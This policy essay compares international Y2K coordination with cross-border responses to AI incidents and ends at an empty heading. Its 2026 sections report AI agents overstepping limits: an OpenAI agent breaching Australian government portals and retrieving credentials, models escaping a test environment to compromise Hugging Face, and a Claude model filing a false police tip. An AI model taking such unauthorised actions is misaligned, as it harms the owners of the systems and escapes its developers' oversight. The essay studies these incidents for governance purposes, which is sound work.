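# What international Y2K coordination teaches about responding to AI incidents across borders

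## The Year 2000 problem and the AI incident

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was the risk that computers storing years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900 and fail or give wrong results. The fault was in business software and in some of the chips that control machines, and most people expected the worst failures at the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. More than 170 countries named a national coordinator, an official who ran the country's Y2K programme and spoke for it abroad. From February 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC), a small body in Washington, linked these officials to one another. Its final report, published in February 2000, recorded minor faults and no serious disruption of critical services.

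An AI system can do harm far from the country where its developers run it. Governments that want to respond to such incidents together have few precedents for joint work on computer faults, and Y2K is the only one in which nearly all of them took part. How much of that effort would apply to AI incidents depends on how similar the two problems are.

### The two-digit year

Jeff Mirich, who directed year 2000 preparation at the electronics company Northrop Grumman, explained the fault to the Daily Bruin (1997) with a birthday. Take someone born on 20 May 1960. A program that needs his age on his birthday in 1999 subtracts 60 from 99 and gets 39, which is right. A year later the same program holds the current year as 00, and the sum becomes

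00 − 60 = −60

when the man is in fact 40. What followed depended on the program. It might stop, or reject the record, or drop the minus sign and carry on with a customer aged 60.

Loans went wrong in the same way. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), took the span from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005, which a lender might need for working out interest. The true answer is seven years. Two-digit subtraction gives 05 − 98 = −93, and the committee listed 93 years among the answers a faulty program might return. An error could also run in the borrower's favour: the GAO, in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), warned that federal systems might show an unpaid student loan as paid off. (The GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is the audit office of the US Congress.)

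Some of these errors appeared years before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88", and 92 − 88 is 4. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) tells her story and a less certain one, in which the British retailer Marks and Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Martyn Thomas had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he was close to the work but also had a stake in its reputation.

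Leaving out the century once made sense because it saved space. According to the Senate committee, memory on an IBM 7094 cost around a dollar a byte in the early 1960s. A punched card had room for 80 characters, and hardly anyone expected the programs to last. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such code and had been proud of the space he saved. Programmers kept using two-digit years after the need to save space had passed, because new software had to exchange data with old software and four-digit years made the exchange more complicated.

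The risk from embedded chips was harder to assess. An embedded chip is a small processor inside something people don't think of as a computer, such as a lift, an infusion pump or a pipeline valve. Most kept no date, but manufacturers had hard-wired two-digit years into some, as Nunno explained to Congress in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999). Estimates of how many would fail varied widely. *The Year 2000* (1998), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reported an expert range of 1 to 3 per cent of as many as 25 billion chips, or 250 million to 750 million devices. British government figures that Thomas cites put the failure rate in tests at about 5 per cent overall, and at 50 to 80 per cent for the more sophisticated systems. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4 per cent of those 83, or roughly three,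 had a problem with 2000.

Even a few faults could matter. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999 as a test. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out.

Remediation meant finding, repairing, replacing and testing the affected systems, and most of the labour was finding the date fields. Nunno noted that remediation was technically simple for any single field. But someone had to read through millions of lines of code to find the fields, often without documentation, and then test each repaired program with every other program it exchanged data with.

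### How a failure crossed a border

A country that had finished its own repairs was still exposed to failures abroad. The Senate Special Committee wrote that even if the United States repaired all its own systems, its economy would remain "at the mercy of the rest of the world", citing the country's dependence on Venezuela for oil and Denmark for insulin. Venezuela was then the largest foreign supplier of oil to the US, and the research firm Gartner judged its preparations to be 9 to 15 months behind those of the US.

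Telephone networks worried officials more than almost anything else because so many other systems relied on them. Willemssen (1998), testifying for the GAO in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, noted that they carried electronic money transfers and the signals that control power distribution and oil and gas pipelines. A US State Department survey of carriers in 113 countries, reproduced by the OECD, found that 51 expected to be ready by the end of 1999, while 29 had not begun or did not know of the problem. Air travel carried a similar risk because an aircraft could leave an airport where everything worked and fly into airspace where the controllers' systems did not. The airlines' association, IATA, planned to publish a map of hazardous flying zones and airports by mid-1999.

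In all these cases a service stops and people notice, but payment failures could be harder to detect. A foreign bank with unrepaired software might keep sending data with wrong dates or sums, and Nunno warned that such data could corrupt a repaired database. Repairing its own software would not protect the receiving bank from this. It could filter incoming data, but it needed to know which partners to distrust.

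In the middle of 1998 few governments could have said. When the World Bank made an informal survey that June, 18 of 127 countries had a national Y2K programme, Willemssen told Congress, and 65 supplied no conclusive data. The international effort grew up around that gap, and most of it fits into about fifteen months:

- 1997: the World Bank's infoDev programme begins outreach to governments on Y2K.
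- 11 December 1998: national Y2K representatives meet at the United Nations in New York, from more than 120 countries by the IYCC's count and "close to 100" by that of the Senate Special Committee.
- February 1999: the IYCC starts work under UN auspices, with World Bank money.
- 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000: the rollover passes round the world, time zone by time zone.
- 1 March 2000: the date the IYCC set for its own closure, one day after the leap day that some programs were also likely to get wrong.

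### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or unauthorised effects that its developer did not intend. The developer is the company that builds and runs the model, and it usually holds the logs of what the model did.

Official definitions of an AI incident tend to depend only on harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that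 includes near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing instruments and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether someone must actually have been harmed.

The words "unauthorised effects" are included because officials could otherwise argue for a long time over whether a model entering a foreign government's computers without breaking anything was an incident or a hazard. That government would want to hear about it either way.

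Incidents cross borders in at least three ways, and they call for different things from the countries on the receiving end.

A model can act on systems in another country. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was using an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) to research public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It reached no individual medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months later.

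A model's output can also harm people in many countries at once, even when no one's systems are breached. Gomez and colleagues describe how the chatbot Grok produced sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, at a peak of roughly 6,700 images an hour. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The estimate does not establish that these users were harmed or that ChatGPT caused the risk factors. But if such harm is occurring, it is spread across countries and has no definite start.

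An AI system may also uncover a flaw in a product used everywhere, such as an operating system or a make of router. The model may have done just what its user asked. The danger comes from the flawed product and from who learns of the flaw before owners have installed a repair. The discovery would be a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definitions, and would become an incident once someone used the flaw to do damage. This case is the most like Y2K, because the same defect is already present in machines all over the world.

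### Five conditions for transfer

The IYCC attributed the cooperation of 1999 to two main causes, a common threat and cross-border dependence. Every country faced the threat, so each had a reason to learn from the others and save money by doing so. Repairing its own systems also did a country limited good if a neighbour it relied on for power or supplies had not repaired its own. The IYCC was judging its own work, but its account of why governments wanted to cooperate is convincing.

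It is less good at explaining why the cooperation worked once countries had started. AI could well involve a common threat and plenty of dependence, and the methods of 1999 might still fail. Those methods also relied on five features of the Y2K problem: everyone knew the date; engineers agreed on the fault; no adversary was exploiting it; the exposed country held the facts about its own systems and could repair them; and openness served each country's own interest. A Y2K method that needs one of these features will transfer only to AI incidents that share it, or for which governments can find a substitute.

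The fixed date let governments plan backwards and staff their desks for one night, and the IYCC credited the "unmovable deadline" with giving the threat its gravity. The deadline was a little less exact than people remember, because programs that handled future dates, such as a card's expiry or a loan's last payment, had to process the year 2000 early. The consultancy Cap Gemini found that 7 per cent of a group of 128 large American companies had already had Y2K problems by December 1997, and 37 per cent by March 1998, figures that the Senate Special Committee repeated. So 1 January 2000 was the expected peak of a longer run of failures. The breach in Australia came with no comparable warning. A newly found software flaw may have a date of sorts, if the finder and the manufacturer agree when to publish the repair.

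People agreed on what the Year 2000 fault was but not on its consequences. Estimates of the worldwide cost that the OECD collected ran from 300 billion to 1.6 trillion dollars (the higher one included lawsuits), and one bank economist put the chance of a serious global recession at 70 per cent. But because the fault was two missing digits in the year, a programmer in Manila and one in Ottawa could look for the same thing and know when they had found it. When an AI model does something its developer did not intend, the cause may be unknown.

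The IYCC's eighteen lessons do not mention that Y2K had no adversary, perhaps because nobody at the time had reason to remark on it. The date triggered the fault, so publishing a list of unrepaired power stations would not have made them fail any sooner. With a flaw that an attacker can exploit, the same list would show the attacker which stations to target. Even during Y2K, some organisations kept their test results private on security grounds, as well as for fear of lawsuits.

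Y2K and AI incidents seem to differ most in who holds the facts. In 1999, system owners often depended on what their suppliers told them, but they could check it. When Shell asked the makers of equipment on its tankers about embedded chips, the makers reported that fewer than 10 per cent were likely to be faulty. Shell then paid for independent tests, which found more than 20 per cent of the shipboard systems non-compliant. It could have the systems tested because it owned the ships. If an AI agent enters a government's portal, the government can examine its own server records and close the hole the agent used, but it cannot repair the model or open the developer's logs to see what the agent was trying to do or where else it went.

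Openness was the weakest of the five even in 1999. The Senate Special Committee found most of its sources reluctant to give details about particular countries, since the least prepared were often those that depended on foreign investment, and a bad report might drive investors away. Countries had a reason to disclose anyway, because rumours spread about those that had put nothing on record, and the IYCC described the time and frustration it took these countries to correct them. A developer deciding whether to report an AI incident has different incentives, because outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about.

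## How governments learned of AI incidents in 2026

For almost twelve weeks in 2026, the Australian government did not know about an incident involving OpenAI's agent and the Services Australia portal. The case is unusually well documented because a senator asked for the correspondence and the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of it.

### An intrusion in June and an email in September

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI did not intend to release the experimental model, which ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access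 to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It then searched the site's technical files for the same figures.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the papers given to parliament. Times are for eastern Australia.

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: the agent enters the portal.
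- July: OpenAI's models break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI begins to review its older training and evaluation runs.
- 11 August: OpenAI discovers the June intrusion.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's security staff find the email.
- 15 September: they confirm that the flaw OpenAI described is real.
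- 19 September: the news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 23 September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the incident in New York.

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before OpenAI noticed and 30 more before it notified the government, a total of 84. He starts from 18 June, the date Albanese gave. That was the date in the United States when the agent got in, but it was already 19 June in Australia. Because his end date is Australian, his total is one day too high, and the gap was 83 days by either country's calendar.

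Nearly two thirds of the delay passed before OpenAI itself knew of the intrusion. A law requiring companies to report within a few days of discovery would therefore have removed most of the 30 days after discovery but none of the 54 days before it. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion while reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review prompted by the July break-in at Hugging Face. Without that break-in, Australia might have waited a good deal longer to learn of the intrusion.

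OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. That is the proper place for an outside researcher to report a flaw in a government website. OpenAI presented its message as a notice about a "security vulnerability", but the company was also reporting that its own software had used the flaw. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message.

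OpenAI could have notified someone more senior. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts the company's Australian staff at about 75, and since July it had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists. A senior government figure told Stone, "They know our phone numbers". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the government received notice, though Marles has said he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

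A slow reporting route is worse when the message describes a security flaw that has not been fixed. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If he is right, the email sat unread for about three times as long as an attacker who knew of the flaw would have needed to exploit it.

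The notice also moved slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office learned of the email only after nine days, about half of which went to a weekend and the agency's technical checks. Some of the delay was sensible, since officials would not want to alarm a prime minister over a possible hoax. By the end, though, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

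### What officials could check for themselves

Services Australia could examine its own side of the incident. Its staff tested whether the flaw existed, worked on repairs and hardened the system, while analysts in an operations centre kept investigating overnight. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, opened a broader investigation. Albanese later told reporters in New York that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, that it was not believed to have reached personal information, and that the evidence so far pointed to no wider compromise of Services Australia's network. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports these findings and his complaint to Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

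For much of the rest, the government relied on OpenAI, whose account changed. In the email of 10 September, the company's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that let a user into a system). On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the access and for its handling of it. According to the details Gibson reproduces from that statement, the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. The later statement may rest on a fuller review, but an official deciding in mid-September whether to change passwords would have had only the first account to go on.

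The list of affected bodies also grew. OpenAI's statement named Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health, and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. These four bodies answer to one federal and two state governments. OpenAI had identified activity at all four in mid-August. By 10 October, the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

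These events were not equally serious. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, which would be a hazard or near miss under the OECD's definitions. At the Victorian health department, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI wrote that it could not tell how far the agents should have had access to this information, because that depended on the department's policies. Classifying the event therefore required both OpenAI's record of what its agents had done and the department's rules on whether it was allowed.

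Stone argues that companies such as OpenAI hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, which gives them power over the response and a chance to obscure their own liability. His opinion piece draws partly on unnamed people in government, but the change in OpenAI's account of the credentials supports his point whether or not the company meant to obscure anything. He also asked officials how much staff time and outside help the incident had required and how much work it had delayed, but none of them could tell him.

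After the announcement, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Signals Directorate, issued an alert called *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. According to White, it advised organisations to use authentication safeguards, keep systems updated and improve their incident response plans. Any organisation could follow this advice, but doing so would not reveal whether one of OpenAI's agents had already accessed its systems. Finding that out would require access to OpenAI's logs or a very careful reading of the organisation's own.

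### What Australia decided in November

On 24 September the government published the terms for a "rapid review" by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), working with the country's cyber security agencies, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would assess whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate. It would cover reporting thresholds, how news of an incident should travel up through government, and what AI firms should have to do during an incident.

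The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it kept the review's findings and the report itself private. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) gives the wording of the recommendations that bear most directly on disclosure:

- Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things.
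- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting timely reports, including reports of near misses. One example is legal protection for developers that disclose, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a hacked organisation shares with its cyber agencies.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

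The word "consider" matters here because, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the recommendations create no new duty to report and set no date for one. Albanese went further in his own remarks, promising legislation in 2027 and an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large fines. The government is considering requiring AI companies to keep security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and respond as standards change.

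The fourth and eighth recommendations will be hard to combine. OpenAI found the June intrusion by searching its own old records, and no Australian official had known to ask for that search. If the results of such a search could become evidence in a criminal case, a company's lawyers would have reason to advise against searching. Protecting companies that disclose would ease the problem, but stronger protection would also leave careless companies with less to fear. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines cannot deter companies this rich and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable. A "reasonable steps" test might satisfy both concerns if courts counted prompt searching and disclosure in a company's favour. The government has not yet said what form any offence would take.

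None of the six obligations would clearly have shortened the 54 days. Rapid notification can start only after someone at the company notices something, and evaluating a model is different from watching what it does during training. In October, a parliamentary committee addressed this problem more directly. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the committee's letter to Albanese, which proposed placing independent experts within leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, and that new monitoring would let its staff stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

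Few countries could probably insist on inspectors. The committee also wanted Australia's security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in the country. Australia has some leverage to demand this because it has land and renewable energy that AI companies want for data centres, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes. Most of the countries whose websites an agent could enter have less to bargain with. Even if they all had as much, a developer could hardly host inspectors from a hundred governments.

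### Hugging Face and the European AI Office

The July incident reached the authorities faster, and one of them already had the job of dealing with it. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to use. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, recounts. OpenAI disclosed this publicly. It also told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. (Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover later ones.)

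Hugging Face seems to have been aware of the intrusion as it happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that AI tools had helped the company "during this attack". At first it could not use the leading commercial models for its defence because of their safeguards, so its staff turned to open-source tools. As a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, it was well placed to notice an intruder and fight back. A government statistics portal is easier to attack, and its owners may have no reason to look for an intruder.

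Other governments could learn from OpenAI's July announcement of the Hugging Face incident that the company's agents were capable of leaving a test and entering someone else's systems. The announcement did not identify the other systems the agents had already entered. OpenAI did not yet know which ones they were, although Australia's portal had been breached weeks earlier.

Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The office was better placed than the Australian government to get answers, because the EU AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer and seek a fine if the developer withholds them. But it was acting under European law, and Australia's own review of what OpenAI had done was still under way.

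### Anthropic's disclosures in October

OpenAI's disclosures led governments to question its competitors. At the Australian parliamentary committee's hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Three days later, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on other websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

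In one of those cases, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the matter "unacceptable".

Anthropic's answer in Australia was consistent with its report three days later, because the committee had asked about Australian systems and the answer covered only those. Governments that question a developer one at a time will tend to learn only about their own systems, and a city police department is unlikely to ask at all. Philadelphia waited two months even though it is in the same country as Anthropic, so distance and borders cannot fully explain Australia's wait.

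### Grok and harm that everyone could see

The case of the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok suggests that hearing about incidents sooner is not always what governments most need. Users were posting the images publicly on the social network X, at a rate of thousands an hour according to Gomez and colleagues, so regulators did not depend on the developer to tell them that something was wrong.

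Governments still acted separately, though they were dealing with the same tool and the same company. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked access to Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the country's online safety law, and the European Commission opened another under its own rules for large online platforms. Some of this separation was reasonable, because countries differ on which images are illegal and whether a government may block a service. But a block in one country did not directly help victims in another, and the company had to answer several authorities about the same facts.

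### Separate inquiries into the same companies

Late detection was the largest part of the delay in Australia and caused the complaint in Philadelphia, but it played little part in the Grok case. It is a problem when nothing visibly breaks, because the affected country then depends on the developer to look for the incident. OpenAI had to search a very large volume of records to find what it reported, and Altman has spoken of petabytes of logs. Stone compares one petabyte to the storage of about 4,000 ordinary iPhones.

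When a developer does find something, it may not know whom to tell. The AI Office was an obvious recipient in the European Union. In Australia, OpenAI picked an inbox meant for the public, and the message then took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cyber security. The activity there touched federal and state bodies, so even one country needed someone to pass the warning on. An incident in twenty countries would multiply the work, and the developer would be choosing twenty addresses at a moment when it also had lawyers and journalists to think about. (Proposals for named contact points come up with the national coordinators of 1999.)

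Separate national inquiries made sense for Y2K because each country was inspecting its own machines. When an incident involves an AI agent, much of the evidence that every government wants is in the developer's logs. Between September and November, OpenAI faced questions from an Australian review, an Australian parliamentary committee and the AI Office. If they do not share what they learn, each may receive a different part of the record, at a different stage of the company's own search.

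The Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September, the day of Albanese's announcement, and heard from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. France called for a framework of independent model evaluations, transparency and clear liability for AI-related cyber incidents. Altman told the council that each government should decide how to put standards into its own law, but that governments should agree on what counts as good evidence, safeguards and oversight. His proposal would leave enforcement to each government and would not by itself require one government to warn another.

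Stanciuc reports that Australia's reviewers also recommended working more closely with other countries. Marles said the OpenAI case was the first of its kind reported to any government. This is true only on a narrow reading, since OpenAI also told the AI Office about Hugging Face, but it helps explain why officials were improvising. PM&C wrote in the terms of reference that the review would inform Australia's part in developing "common standards for safety incident reporting" around the world, so governments were still working on those standards two weeks after OpenAI's email arrived.

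## The national coordinators and the centre that linked them

For many of the officials who went to the United Nations on 11 December 1998, the meeting was their first duty as a national Y2K coordinator, the magazine CIO reported in describing how much work remained. The invitation itself may have prompted some governments to appoint a coordinator, since they had to choose someone to send, and this gave other countries a person to contact from then on.

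### Eight weeks' notice

Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, called the meeting as chairman of its Working Group on Informatics. Much of the group's work was getting member states email and online access to UN documents. It had dealt with Y2K since 1996, but Kamal realised only later how few governments were discussing the problem with their neighbours and trading partners. Many had "barely begun to consider national responses", he said in Computerworld's *United Nations tackle Y2K* (1998), and nobody reliably knew how prepared the world was.

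He gave governments eight weeks' notice. UN observers cited by CIO said a conference with that many countries usually takes one or two years to organise. The United Nations' *International cooperation in the field of informatics* (1999) records that World Bank money helped the delegates attend. According to a United Nations (1998) press release, coordinators from Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, the Philippines, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States helped organise the conference. Seven of these nine countries were still taking part when the steering committee held its last scheduled call in January 2000.

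John Koskinen, who chaired the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, recalled in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that probably half of the 120 or so countries represented "weren't sure exactly what this problem meant". According to a United Nations (1998) account of the opening, Joseph Connor, the UN's under-secretary-general for management, told the delegates that they had 386 days left, about 260 of them working days. Experts then reported on banking, telecommunications, nuclear power, oil and gas, shipping and aviation. In one of several sessions closed to the press, a speaker from the UN's civil aviation agency read out the names of countries that had not answered its surveys about air traffic control.

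CIO wrote that the meeting's biggest accomplishment was perhaps social. The delegates met one another, and the organisers gave them a directory of the coordinators' contact details. "We don't have time for the normal diplomatic procedures," Koskinen said. The UN later posted the list on its public website. The OECD had already printed about three pages of government contact points in its own Y2K report that autumn, but many of the people on the UN's list had now spent a day at the same meeting.

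They also agreed to work in regional groups. The Asian group organised its own meetings, and the South Americans met through Mercosur, their trade bloc. According to the IYCC, the coordinators wanted a central body to pull these efforts together. That body opened in February 1999, about two months after the December meeting, and the United Nations (1999) also described it as a follow-up to that meeting.

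When the coordinators returned to New York on 22 June 1999, Koskinen counted 173 countries. Carlos Braga, who ran the World Bank's Y2K programme, said that over 100 developing countries had started national programmes, compared with fewer than 10 in January 1998. (His figures come from an Associated Press report in the United Church of God's *In Brief... World Looking Better Prepared for Y2K*.) The December meeting doesn't account for all of this increase, because the World Bank had been urging governments to act since 1997 and 2000 was getting closer. But the meeting gave governments a reason to name a coordinator more than a year before the rollover.

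### Between the UN and the World Bank

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) worked under the auspices of Kamal's working group, and the World Bank funded it directly. Several governments and an international alliance of information technology associations gave help in kind. National coordinators and Braga sat on its steering committee, according to Government Executive's *International Y2K effort launched* (1999). Yet the IYCC was "never an official arm of either the U.N ...", according to its final report.

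The IYCC was also very small. Its director, Bruce McConnell, had been chief of information policy and technology at the US Office of Management and Budget. In CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions* (2000), he put its leadership and staff at five. Wolf (1999) reported in *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* that its budget was $1 million. The US government's Y2K monitoring centre was going to cost about $40 million, and Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999) quotes a senator who wondered whether that was wise for a centre that would run so briefly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the American centre had to collect emergency reports from federal, state and local bodies and from companies, and the IYCC's budget probably leaves out much of the help it received in kind.

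The loose legal status saved time. With UN and World Bank backing, McConnell's staff could deal directly with a country's coordinator without waiting for a foreign ministry to pass on the message. Nobody had to negotiate a treaty before the centre could open.

It may also have kept some politics out. The United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations, and the IYCC was based in Washington and run by a former American official. Carlos Jarque of Mexico, the regional coordinator for Central America and the Caribbean, nonetheless told reporters in June 1999 that Cuba had attended every session of his group and would host the next one (United Nations, *Press Conference by Chairman of Working Group on Informatics*, 1999). Olivia Bosch, one of the independent reviewers of the IYCC's final report, made a similar point about the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. She wrote in *The Y2K Issue and Implications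 for Future International Cooperation* that this level of cooperation might otherwise have been impossible in such circumstances. Indian and Pakistani forces were fighting in Kashmir while Pakistan's ambassador was chairing the June meeting.

It probably helped that a government could admit to faulty software without accusing anyone or confessing to anything.

The drawback was that the IYCC could make requests of countries but could not require them to act or even reply. It also could not approve public spending. It acknowledged in its final report that this required formal channels and that institutions varied greatly in how fast they moved. In June 1999 Kamal said that the World Bank's existing trust fund would not cover poorer countries' needs and that other governments would have to contribute. The centre could help make that case to those governments, but they would decide whether to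 contribute.

### Bulletins, conferences and open doors

About every ten days, the IYCC sent an electronic bulletin to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries. This averaged more than two per country, so in many places the news did not depend on one official reading it. The centre counted 45 conferences in eight regions, close to one a week if most took place between February and December 1999. The steering committee met five times and held conference calls in between. Staff made joint plans with more than 20 other organisations, including the European Commission and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

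Five people could hardly have run 45 conferences alone, so much of the work must have fallen to the regional coordinators. They included Amable Aguiluz of the Philippines, Mario Tagarinski of Bulgaria and Jarque, who was also running Mexico's national programme at the time.

Working by region made sense because neighbours often had the same worries. Many countries in the Caribbean group were small islands that depended on ships, so the group spent more time on shipping and food than other groups did. Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands shared an electricity grid and were working together to stop one failure from setting off others. A single worldwide agenda would have left little time for either problem.

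The calls became more frequent at the rollover. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2000) listed five calls between 1 and 4 January, three of them within 16 hours on New Year's Day, Japanese time. Some of the participants had by then worked together for more than a year, and they did not need to check who the others were or whether they could speak for their governments.

Towards the end of 1999, the people involved adopted a practice the IYCC called "pushing on any open door". They asked for help wherever they might get it and did not ask again where they met little interest. With weeks to go, this was a sensible use of a small staff, because pursuing reluctant institutions would have left less time for willing ones.

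This way of working is risky because the institutions that don't answer may be the ones with the most to fix. Countries could be hard to reach too. When a journalist asked about North Korea in June 1999, Aguiluz could say only that his regional group would try to contact it. Y2K coordination could work despite some gaps like this. If one country stayed silent, its neighbours had to plan around the gap, but the other coordinators could still learn from one another and repair their own systems.

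### The last scheduled call

On 4 January 2000, coordinators from ten countries discussed a draft public statement on a call with the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC), the European Commission, the World Bank, the UN and a representative of the energy sector. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), most accepted the draft but wanted to look for an alternative to the word "relax" in the passage on monitoring. The IYCC published its *Statement of International Y2K Steering Committee* (2000) the same day, a speed few international bodies can match, and the text referred to a "reduced" level of monitoring.

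The participants then discussed whether to keep the network going with a new purpose, making the internet available to as many people as possible. Several were keen. The World Bank's representative doubted that anyone would accept the proposal as it stood, because many similar programmes already existed. The UN's participant praised the aim but named some of those programmes. McConnell agreed that they should avoid duplication and asked for volunteers to refine the idea. He then said this was the last scheduled call.

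The IYCC had set 1 March as its closing date. Koskinen's council in Washington stayed open to monitor the leap day and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). By the time McConnell wrote his article for CIO, he was president of a firm called McConnell International.

The coordinators' network did survive. The UN had hoped since mid-1999 that it would be useful for other work in information technology, and McConnell wrote that it had "morphed" into a network of senior government technology officials from more than 100 countries, under the same UN working group. Its first project was information security. After the "I Love You" virus of 2000, the members began reviewing one another's computer crime laws, intending to produce a guide to best practice.

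Comparing laws is useful work, but it is very different from what the coordinators had been doing at New Year. A group can do it by correspondence over many months, and nobody has to answer the telephone at night. The new network was also smaller, and its members were different kinds of official. McConnell called information security "like Y2K without a fixed date", and the lack of a date partly explains the change, because it gave governments less reason to keep senior people on call.

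Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster. They base this on cases such as Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Governments did organise for Y2K before anything broke, but most of what they had built was gone three months after the danger passed. That is consistent with the paper's claim that foresight alone rarely produces lasting rules.

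### Contact points for AI incidents

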